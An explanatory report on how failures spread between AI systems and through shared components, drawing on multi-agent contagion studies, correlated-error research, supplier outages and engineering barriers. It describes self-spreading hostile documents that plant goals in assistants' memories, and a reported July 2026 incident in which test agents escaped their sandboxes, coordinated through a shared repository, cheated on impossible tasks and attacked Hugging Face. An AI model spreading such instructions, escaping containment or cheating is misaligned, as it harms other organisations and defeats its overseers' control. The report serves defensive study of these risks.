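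*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the experiment closest to a setting where AI systems have separate owners. It simulates workplaces and private households in which each person has an assistant with its own files and memory. The assistants cannot contact each other, but their users exchange ordinary documents and ask the assistants to read and write them. The experimenters gave one assistant a hostile document and counted how many others ended up storing the document's goal. The table also gives the share of runs in which the goal reached at least the fourth assistant in a chain.

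| Model behind the assistants | Assistants reached | Runs that reached a fourth assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In larger simulations with thirty assistants and three hostile documents, the attack reached 60 to 80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those on the two most susceptible models. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next infected document can start it again.

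Most partitions would not have stopped this, just as they would not stop a failure from spreading through a web page that one AI system writes and another reads. Stopping it would have required a wall between each assistant and its user's documents, which would have left the assistant with little to do.

Two features of the simulations probably make the numbers higher than they would be in real use. All the assistants in a simulation ran on the same model, and the experimenters had tuned the attack to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that contagious instructions often fail to carry over from one model to another, so a mixed population should be harder to infect. The attack also depended on assistants having permission to send files to an outside service. Tuning the attack to GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The experimenters gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, and they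 do not take this as evidence that Grok is immune.

### Work that lands on other systems

A system that stops working can harm others without sending them anything. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent crashes and ambulances take the hospital's patients to a second hospital, whose agent has to place twice as many. If that agent fails under the load, a third hospital receives the patients of both. A partition between the agents would not prevent this, because the extra load comes from the arriving patients and not from messages between agents.

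Within software, a failure usually spreads through waiting. When one tool responds slowly, the program that coordinates the tools holds its request open, which uses up memory and blocks further requests. Paul and Nandy report ten such incidents, and in eight of them a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80% within minutes. Retrying can also add load. In another incident, a program repeated a failing request for a whole weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges.

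A wall helps here if it divides the resources. In tests on an artificial system, Paul and Nandy gave each component its own memory, connections and quota of requests, without needing to change the messages between components. The share of simultaneous requests that a fault affected fell from 78% to 28%, while peak memory use rose by 18%.

The evidence on shifted load between separately owned AI systems is mostly hypothetical. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant relies on documents that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. The action puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools delay the recovery by reusing the same wrong information. The scenario is reasonable and shows how bad information can turn into physical load.

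### How the layout of connections changes the spread

An agent that can reach everyone spreads a failure faster than one that has to go through others. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two layouts of their six-agent team. In one, the infected agent could write to every other agent, while in the other it could write to only one, which was connected to the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the idea in the second layout, although it sometimes got through. The comparison somewhat overstates the second layout's advantage, because the experimenters had developed the ideas in the fully connected team.

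Earlier work also supports removing some connections between agents, but not all of them. *Topology Matters* (2025), which is about leaks of private information, cites findings that fully connected teams are particularly vulnerable to attack. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reports that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors and still preserve useful information.

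Which connections are removed seems to matter a great deal. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of all transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its run. An operator who screened a few widely read documents could therefore stop much of the spread. Applying the same rule to every pair of systems would mostly restrict connections that would not have transmitted anything.

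Shared memory acts as a hub of this kind, since one bad entry is available to every agent that reads the store. Jing and colleagues consider it a high-risk surface and note that it makes returning to a clean state much harder, but they give no figures. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims, reuse them as premises and reinforce them through repetition. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), an agent may then treat agreement among other agents as evidence that a claim is correct. If three agents have all read the same wrong note, a fourth could easily mistake their agreement for three independent confirmations.

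An attack can spread widely even among decentralised assistants with private memories. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it reached most of them in the larger runs. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) tested how agents settle on common conventions. Longer memory made centralised groups settle faster, but it made decentralised groups settle more slowly and left them with more rival conventions. If errors behave like conventions, which nobody has established, a long memory would help a centralised team agree on a mistake quickly and make a decentralised team more likely to keep several conflicting beliefs.

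### What barriers achieved in tests

Barriers work best close to the origin of the failure. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows false claims through a chain of agents, each of which sees only the previous agent's text. With no checks, 60.7% of the claims survived to the end. A single check on the final output reduced this only to 58.4%, whereas checks at every hand-off reduced it to 16.2%. Each rewrite removed some of the detail a checker needs, so the chance that a false claim would escape detection rose from 24.6% at the earliest hand-off to 89.3% at the last.

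Simple measures worked surprisingly well against contagious instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions, which made them almost completely immune. The protection held when the experimenters tried to develop ideas that would get past it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to abandon the contagious instructions. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a filter on what assistants write to memory caught every infected entry from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the filter might be better able to evade it. Both measures leave the connection open and act on what comes through it, so they are more like a gateway than a wall.

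Paul and Nandy report the most impressive containment result. In their tests, circuit breakers cut the mean depth of a cascade, meaning the number of components a failure reaches, from 3.8 to 0.4, a reduction of 89%. They used their 150 incidents to list 23 types of failure, then built a test system with six parts: a query router, a document search, a component that reorders the search results, a language model, a set of four tools and a coordinator. They deliberately caused each type of failure, running 100 trials with each safeguard and 100 without. A breaker opened when a component failed five times within thirty seconds. The components that depended on the failed one then received a prepared fallback response immediately instead of waiting.

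The arithmetic is consistent and the design is sensible for its purpose, but the result is much narrower than the headline suggests. The drop from 3.8 to 0.4 happened in the test system, and the 150 incidents only supplied the list of failures. The test system had one architecture and one owner, who could see every component and place a breaker wherever it was useful. The language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small and dated. Paul and Nandy call the figures indicative and note that real systems may have more than twenty components and people in the loop.

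A breaker also has to recognise a failure before it can open. Most AI failures look like normal responses but have bad content, so Paul and Nandy want breakers to monitor output quality as well as error codes, though quality is much harder to measure. Even with that monitoring, a breaker with their settings would not have opened for the bank's feed, because it needs five failures in thirty seconds and the feed delivers only one number a day.

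A mistake in one of the incident reports raises some doubt about how carefully they were checked. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript program, and then failed a strict equality test. Both languages normally store such numbers in a format that cannot distinguish these two values, so the test would have succeeded. The mistake does not affect the breaker experiment, but it makes the precise percentages drawn from the incidents a little harder to trust.

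### Cascades outside the laboratory

Nearly all the figures on spread come from experiments in which the researchers controlled every agent. The main exception is Paul and Nandy's collection of 97 incidents from public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 34% of these incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed to others. These were real cascades, but they spread between parts of the same product, not from one company's AI system to another's. Paul and Nandy also left out external causes such as cloud outages, unless the product's design had made them worse, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often systems fail together because they share a service.

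Agents with many different owners met on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts within 72 hours that carried instructions aimed at AI readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading ideas on the network, but no evidence that any had been very successful. The researchers had trouble getting such ideas to spread even in a local imitation of Moltbook, where agents were more suspicious of a social network than of a direct message, and unrelated posts diluted the contagious ones.

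According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has seen instructions that copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages, but they emerged during the adversarial training of its own models and had no effect outside simulated tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and operated inside the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for days before anyone detected them. That failure crossed from one owner to another through a break-in, not through one company's AI accepting another's output and passing it on.

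None of this work documents a cascade through several separately owned AI systems in ordinary use, like the one in the city. Such cascades may be rare, perhaps because most companies still put people between their own AI and everyone else's, or they may be happening unnoticed. Silent failures took days to detect even inside a single product, where one operator had all the logs. The bank, the power company and the hospital would each see only their own part of a cascade.

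## Failures that separate systems share through common components

Separate organisations sometimes fail at the same time because they rely on the same supplier. These failures have a long public record, unlike cascades between separately owned AI systems. In the city, the AI company's faulty update reaches the bank, the power company and the hospital over three separate links, so a wall between the bank and the power company does not block it.

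Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, break a common-cause failure in digital control systems into a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause. In the city, the cause is the misreading of decimal points, and the coupling mechanism is an update that all three systems receive at once. The AI company can remove the cause by testing the update properly. Its customers can weaken the coupling by installing updates on different days or by renting different models, but partitions between the customers neither remove the cause nor weaken the coupling.

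### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that hit all the components together, and the rest arises separately in each. If two systems each fail with probability p on a given day, the chance that both fail is approximately

P(both) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The first term covers common causes and the second covers coincidences. Suppose p is 1%. With no common causes, both systems fail on 0.01% of days. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%, for a total of about 0.11%. Joint failures are then about eleven times as frequent, even though each system is individually as reliable as before.

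To see what a partition adds, suppose the two systems are also connected and one in ten failures that start in one system spreads to the other.

| How the two systems are related | Chance that both fail on a given day |
|---|---|
| Walled off, no common causes | 0.01% |
| Walled off, a tenth of failures from common causes | 0.11% |
| Connected, with the same common causes | 0.29% |

In this example the partition prevents just over 60% of joint failures. Common causes account for more than nine tenths of those that remain, and neither a stronger wall nor more backups of the same kind would prevent them. With three such systems behind walls, the chance that all of them fail is still 0.10%, compared with 0.0001% if their failures were independent.

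The beta factor model is crude. It assumes that a common cause brings down every component in the group, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a documentation page for reliability software. But a bad update to a shared AI model might ruin the hospital's schedules and barely affect the fraud detector, which handles much simpler inputs. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which can represent a cause that disables, for example, two pumps out of four.

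The value of β is also hard to estimate. Shorthill and colleagues note that most models of common-cause failure take their parameters from operating records. A nuclear operator can look up decades of pump failures, but AI systems change every few months, so their records are short and soon out of date. The nearest substitute is to give many models the same questions and measure how often they fail on the same ones.

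### What AI systems have in common

Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, including data, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. They warn that a compromise anywhere in this chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same risk.

The base model is the most obvious shared component. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and thousands of products run on them, directly or after further training. A blind spot in the base model is likely to appear in many of these products, though further training may remove it from some.

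Rival companies' models also learn from overlapping collections of public text, mostly use the same transformer design, and go through similar training on human feedback. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong dose of a drug, models from several companies may repeat the error. The companies may also rent computers from the same cloud provider or use the same open-source library to run their models. Sanyal and colleagues' plan for a national repository of algorithms would add another shared component.

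Updates make these shared failures more dangerous because they can break every product that uses a model on the same afternoon. A weakness that has been in the model since its release appears at different times in different products, as each happens to receive an input that triggers it.

Customers often cannot see which components they share. The bank knows which AI company it pays, but probably not which libraries and data centres that company depends on. Thapa and colleagues recommend more transparency through an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI product. With such lists, the bank and the power company could at least find out whether switching one of them to a different AI company would make them more independent of each other.

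### How often different models make the same mistakes

Concern about shared algorithms predates current language models. Around 2021 and 2022, Kleinberg and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman, and others wrote about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of this work was about hiring, where one bad score could shut an applicant out of every job. An obvious solution was for employers to use different algorithms.

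Using different algorithms helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes will be more similar.

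Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of twenty employers picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% who would have got none if the employers had ranked people at random. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job and good recruiters would have rejected them too.

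Later studies show much the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Correlation is a more useful measure for the beta-factor model. It is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. For two systems with the same failure rate p and a correlation ρ,

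P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When failures are rare, ρ is almost the same as β. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. If the same correlation held for two systems that each fail on 1% of days, both would fail on 0.40% of days, forty times as often as independent systems. This extrapolation is very rough because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the questions, and nobody knows whether rare failures in ordinary use are equally correlated.

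Kohli also converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. A panel of k models with mean correlation ρ is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent models. For the nine judges this gives 2.2, and no panel with the same correlation could exceed 2.6, however many models joined it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would have done this less than once. However, "wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people about sentences that can be ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Human annotators disagreed with the majority too, but much more independently of one another.

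Copies of a single model provide little independence. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten was slightly less accurate than one agent alone.

Some of the highest published correlations should be interpreted with more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If something happens that nobody could have expected, three sensible forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction, even if they have no sources in common.

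Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a whole population fails together. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all days and every pair is independent. All three could fail together on a quarter of days or never, depending on how the third system's failures relate to the combination of the other two. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured failures of the whole group directly, using 67 models from 21 providers. All the models were wrong together on 5.2% of a set of competition maths questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. On coding tasks, checked by running the code, the figure was 7.9%.

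The maths result is based on only 17 of 330 questions. A mistake in the answer key or the automatic grading would also look like a failure of every model, so a few of the 17 may not be real failures. Still, Chen's result is a reason not to estimate the risk of a national failure by testing two systems at a time.

### Traits that pass through training data

A shared base model can also make one system more susceptible to faults in another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to strongly favor something, such as cats, and had it write sequences of random numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes came to favor cats too, although its training data did not mention animals.

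The effect combines transmission and common cause. The trait passes between the models through training data, which a partition can block, but whether it takes hold depends largely on what the two models have in common. Inspecting the data at a gateway would not reveal the trait, because the data contains only numbers.

The evidence is strongest for models with the same base. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points after training on unrelated text from a teacher with that skill, and by 32.5 points in a modified version of the experiment. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it learned the task easily when trained on it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

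In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences passed between small models that had started from different random weights, and even between two with different architectures, Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B. Those two have similar tokenizers, the components that split text into the units a model processes. Models from different makers may therefore be less separate in this respect than they appear.

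It is unclear how much this matters outside experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) find in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA that takes little compute, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions differed from those used in training. A company that trains its model on another system's output should probably worry more about ordinary mistakes in the data than about hidden traits.

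### Outages at shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for software that protects Windows computers from attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Sanyal later cited this outage in support of walls between sectors, but such walls would not have helped because the update crashed each computer separately.

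A wall between a customer and CrowdStrike would have blocked the faulty update, but also every update that protected against new attacks. Sending the update to a small group of machines first would have helped far more, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards.

On 20 October 2025, two automated programs that manage internet addresses at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and left a database service in Northern Virginia without a valid address. Amazon took about fifteen hours to restore everything. The outage-tracking service Downdetector received more than 17 million reports from users of products such as Snapchat, Lloyds Bank and the AI search engine Perplexity.

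In this outage, partitions inside Amazon were more useful than partitions between its customers. A wall between Lloyds and Perplexity would have kept neither of them running. Amazon divides its cloud into geographical regions, and most services in the other regions stayed up, so a customer with a standby copy in one of them had a good chance of staying online. The failure also cascaded inside Amazon, because the service that starts new virtual servers depended on the database, and other services depended on those servers. Fewer dependencies between Amazon's own services could have made the outage shorter.

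On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models were slow or unavailable for much of the day. Separating those products from one another would not have restored any of them, because they all depended on OpenAI's servers. Products that could switch to another company's model were better off.

In August and September 2025, three software faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. One fault sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration. At its peak, it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service, but only 0.18% of requests to the same model through Amazon's cloud. The separate installation largely protected Amazon's customers because the fault was in the system that ran the model, not in the model's weights.

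A silent fault like this is worse for the bank and the hospital than an outage, because each may assume the problem is in its own data.

### A repository shared by isolated agents

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how a shared component can defeat a partition. OpenAI meant to keep agents fully isolated from one another while it tested their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through a software repository they all used. Within a week they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

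The repository acted as a channel between the agents, so this part of the failure was transmission. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox but left every sandbox connected to the same repository. Separate repositories would have closed this channel.

The incident also had common causes, which separate repositories would not have removed. Through an oversight, many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they responded by looking for ways to cheat. Many also ran on the same few models. When they came across the other agents' plan, hundreds made the same decision to join, even though they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the incident as a sign that near-identical agents can fail together, and notes that few of the agents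 refused. With better walls, the agents could not have organised a joint attack, but many would probably still have tried to cheat on their own.

### Diversity as a remedy

The natural remedy for failures caused by shared components is to give each system different components. Software engineers proposed this in the 1970s as N-version programming. Several teams independently write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the chance that two versions fail together is tiny.

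Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether mistakes in separately written programs are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program ran on a million random test cases.

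Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching. For example, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, in which case the angle between them can be either 180 degrees or zero, depending on their arrangement. Several programmers remembered both cases, but others forgot one. Some parts of the problem were hard, and people working separately got the same parts wrong.

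This experiment's figures also show a large benefit from diversity, although engineers often cite it as proof that diversity does not work. On average, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13. That is 36 times as often as independence predicts, but less than a fiftieth as often as one program failed alone. In the beta-factor model, β was roughly 2%. These averages are approximate because one bad program accounted for half of all failures.

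Knight and Leveson drew a limited conclusion from their experiment, which covered one application and used small programs written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that engineers should not assume that versions fail independently when calculating reliability, but did not say that engineers should never use several versions. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

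Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. Having one model write all the versions would be a mistake, since ten versions from the same model may be little more reliable than one. Using different models is better, but the correlations above suggest that these models are much less independent than Knight and Leveson's students were.

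Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to check product data, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Even so, the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. They had pairs of models judge simple claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in mixed-family pairs than in same-family pairs (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9% of cases compared with 9.8%). With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed-family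 pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Differences in accuracy mattered far more, and the rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs. A bank that wants a second model to check its first should therefore consider the second model's accuracy as well as who made it.

This result probably understates the value of diversity for reliable systems. Many joint errors between models that are often wrong are coincidences, which lowering the correlation does not prevent. When errors are rare, nearly all joint errors come from the correlation, so lowering it removes a larger share of them. If two systems each fail on 1% of days, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 0.37% to 0.27% of days, a cut of more than a quarter.

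There may be a better way to choose models than by company. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by how well their answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together. Answers with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Under majority vote, groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs few resources and no access to the models' weights.

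Most of these studies test whether several models together can produce one better answer. Diversity is more promising as a way to keep the city's bank, power company and hospital from all failing on the same day. In the Colombian law test, the best of the fifteen models was wrong on 9.5% of questions, so fifteen courts that all used it would all be wrong on those questions. If each court used a different model, all fifteen would be wrong on only 1.6% of questions.

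If the courts used different models, most of them would have a worse one and make more mistakes overall. A regulator who wants to prevent national failures may accept this, but an individual court has little reason to. The same conflict arises whenever one product is clearly the best, so diversity is unlikely to develop by itself. Building additional models is also very expensive.

Systems that differ in one component may still share another. If the hospital changes to a second AI company that rents servers in the same Amazon region as the first, it has protected itself against a bad model update but not against an outage in that region. It is also difficult to prove that diverse systems are independent enough for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence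 at the extreme reliability such uses require, because failures would be so rare that testers could not wait long enough to see them.

Different versions also need a way to resolve disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that each compared the output of two programs. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference disconnected the flap controls, and the crew could still land with backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a difference turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, but a power company whose two load forecasts disagree still has to buy some amount of electricity.

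Some diversity is easy to add. If the AI company gave its new version to the bank on Monday, the power company on Wednesday and the hospital on Friday, the decimal error would probably appear at the bank first. Security fixes may be too urgent to stagger in this way, and a fault that takes a month to appear would still reach everyone. Hospital staff who can book theatres by hand also add diversity, since they depend on neither the AI company nor its cloud provider.

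## Firebreaks, bulkheads and other barriers in engineering and finance

Foresters, shipbuilders, engineers and bank regulators have long used barriers to keep one failure from causing others. Nobody has yet tried partitions between AI systems on a large scale, so these older barriers provide some of the best evidence available. Their record is mixed, and the firebreak, which Sanyal and colleagues chose as their model, has one of the weaker records.

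### Firebreaks

Crews clear a firebreak of everything that burns, whereas on a fuel break they only thin or replace the vegetation so that an arriving fire burns less fiercely. Recommended widths for firebreaks range from 2–10 metres in one Australian district to 30–90 metres in Chinese forests, according to *Effectiveness of firebreaks*, a review by Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026).

Most of the good measurements concern fuel breaks in southern California. *Comparing the role of fuel breaks across southern California national forests* (Syphard, Keeley and Brennan, 2011) combined maps of the breaks in four forests with records of 641 fires between 1980 and 2007 and interviews with firefighters. On average, only 23% of the fires met a fuel break. Depending on the forest, 22% to 47% of those fires stopped at the break and 29% to 65% crossed it. In the remaining cases, the break held part of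 the fire or slowed it enough to help the crews.

In the three forests with enough cases for a detailed analysis, Syphard and colleagues found only four fires that stopped at firebreaks without firefighters. The breaks helped mainly by giving crews access and a place to work, and the researchers warn that people who expect more may have a "false sense of security". The records leave out very small fires, some of which may have stopped unaided.

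*A Quantitative Analysis of Fuel Break Effectiveness Drivers in Southern California* (Gannon et al., 2023) covers 22 large fires in the same forests from 2017 to 2020. Of the total fuel-break length that the fires reached, 27.9% held, and this rate depended heavily on what crews did.

| Condition of the fuel break | Share of length that held |
|---|---|
| No fireline and no drops from aircraft nearby | 12.7% |
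| Both a fireline and drops from aircraft | 68.1% |
| No recorded treatment in the previous ten years | 25.4% |
| Treated in the previous ten years | 38.5% |

Some of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from crews choosing to work in better weather. The overall rate may also understate how often fuel breaks stop fires, because the study covered only fires that had grown past 200 hectares and so left out any that a fuel break stopped before then.

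Fires cross gaps mostly by throwing embers, which are pieces of burning plant material, over them. In south-eastern Australia, embers started new fires 0.9 kilometres away on average and up to 13.9 kilometres, much further than the width of any firebreak in the guidelines. In 2023 a Canadian fire crossed Okanagan Lake, which is nearly 3 kilometres wide. Strong wind and dry vegetation produce more embers and make them more likely to start a fire where they land, so firebreaks tend to fail in the weather that produces the worst fires.

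Firebreaks also need constant upkeep, because plants grow back and some of the new ones are highly flammable grasses. Zong and colleagues cite an evaluation of a planned national network in Portugal that would cost €550 to €21,000 per kilometre. Simulations projected that the network would reduce the number of large fires by 13% and spending on fighting them by €11 million a year, but over 35% of large fires would still get through. Clearing land also breaks up habitats, and a very wide gap can let in wind that makes a fire spread faster. *Configurations of fuel break networks influence landscape-level fire-risk in Southern California* (Johnson, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which fuel breaks without crews sometimes increased the area burned, because the altered vegetation changed how the fire behaved.

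Fuel breaks are still useful. The Bureau of Land Management's *Nine Miles of Prevention* (2026) describes an American fire that lost intensity as soon as it reached one, which let crews stop it there, potentially saving hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agency is not a neutral judge, but its account fits the Californian findings. Weise, Brussee and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective assessment of fuel break effectiveness for containing rangeland wildfires*, likewise found that fuel breaks in the sagebrush country of the western United States worked best where crews could easily reach them.

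There is surprisingly little evidence on how well fuel breaks work, given how old the technique is. A rapid review, *Fuel breaks need more regime-scale empirical research*, started with 1,585 articles and found only six that measured effectiveness across many fires over time.

### Ship bulkheads

A bulkhead is a watertight wall across a ship's hull that confines flooding to the damaged compartments. Designers decide how many compartments the ship can lose and still float. The Titanic was designed to float with any two flooded, a sensible allowance for a collision at the wall between two compartments. It could also have floated with the first four flooded, according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect*.

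The iceberg scraped along the Titanic's side and opened six of its watertight compartments. The leak in the sixth was small, but flooding in the first five was enough to sink the ship. The weight of the water pulled the bow down until water rose above the bulkhead behind them and poured into the sixth compartment. That pulled the bow lower, and the water went over the next bulkhead too.

The sinking of the Titanic combined common-cause failure with transmission. One iceberg breached several compartments that the design had treated as separate, and the flooding then spread over the tops of the bulkheads. Regulators did not catch the weakness. The bulkheads were higher than an official committee had required in 1894, according to the Inquiry's chapter on the Board of Trade's Administration.

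Higher bulkheads might have saved the Titanic, depending on how far the damage extended. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry was advised that, given the damage known for certain, the ship would have stayed afloat if the bulkhead behind the sixth compartment had reached a higher deck. The Inquiry was less sure whether the seventh compartment, a boiler room, had also been damaged. In Mark Chirnside's *FAQ*, the naval architect Edward Wilding answers that if it had, the ship would have sunk even with bulkheads as high as the funnels. Confining damage to one part of a system can also sometimes make that part fail faster. The Inquiry concluded that leaving the doors between the rear compartments open would probably have delayed the sinking somewhat, because water flowing towards the stern would have kept the bow up a little.

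Bulkheads have doors and hatches so that crews can pass through them. In November 2018 the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker, ran aground and later sank. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS ‘Helge Ingstad’* (2021) found that closing the doors, hatches and other openings could have prevented the sinking. Water also entered one room through the hollow propeller shafts, a flaw in the bulkheads themselves, but calculations showed that this was not decisive.

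The doors stayed open partly because the crew had run hoses and cables through them for portable pumps to fight the flood. One deck that was important for keeping the ship afloat also had many hatches, because sailors used it for work in port. The frigate's operators had never properly learned that its designers had assumed this deck would be watertight.

### Power grids

A protective relay monitors a power line and opens a switch to disconnect the line when the readings suggest a fault, such as a short circuit through a tree. This protects the line and the equipment around it. But the power it was carrying immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload, so disconnecting a line, unlike clearing a firebreak, can spread the failure.

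The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people, according to the interim report *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). High-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed, and relays disconnected them. As power moved to the remaining lines, backup relays meant to detect distant short circuits responded to heavy load and low voltage as if they were a fault, and disconnected lines that were overloaded but otherwise sound.

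Without those relays, the lines might have carried the extra load for another 15 minutes or an hour, perhaps long enough for operators to recognise the problem. The relays made the blackout spread much faster and further, though they did not start it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators thought the trouble had been manageable for about three and a half hours and that FirstEnergy might have prevented the wider collapse by cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron. Once out of control, the cascade crossed much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in seven minutes.

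Engineers can also deliberately split a grid into islands that each supply themselves. An island survives only if supply matches demand almost immediately. If it has 900 megawatts of generation and 1,200 megawatts of demand, automatic equipment has to disconnect about 300 megawatts of demand within seconds. Planners therefore look for places to cut where little power is flowing, and keep enough generation on each side.

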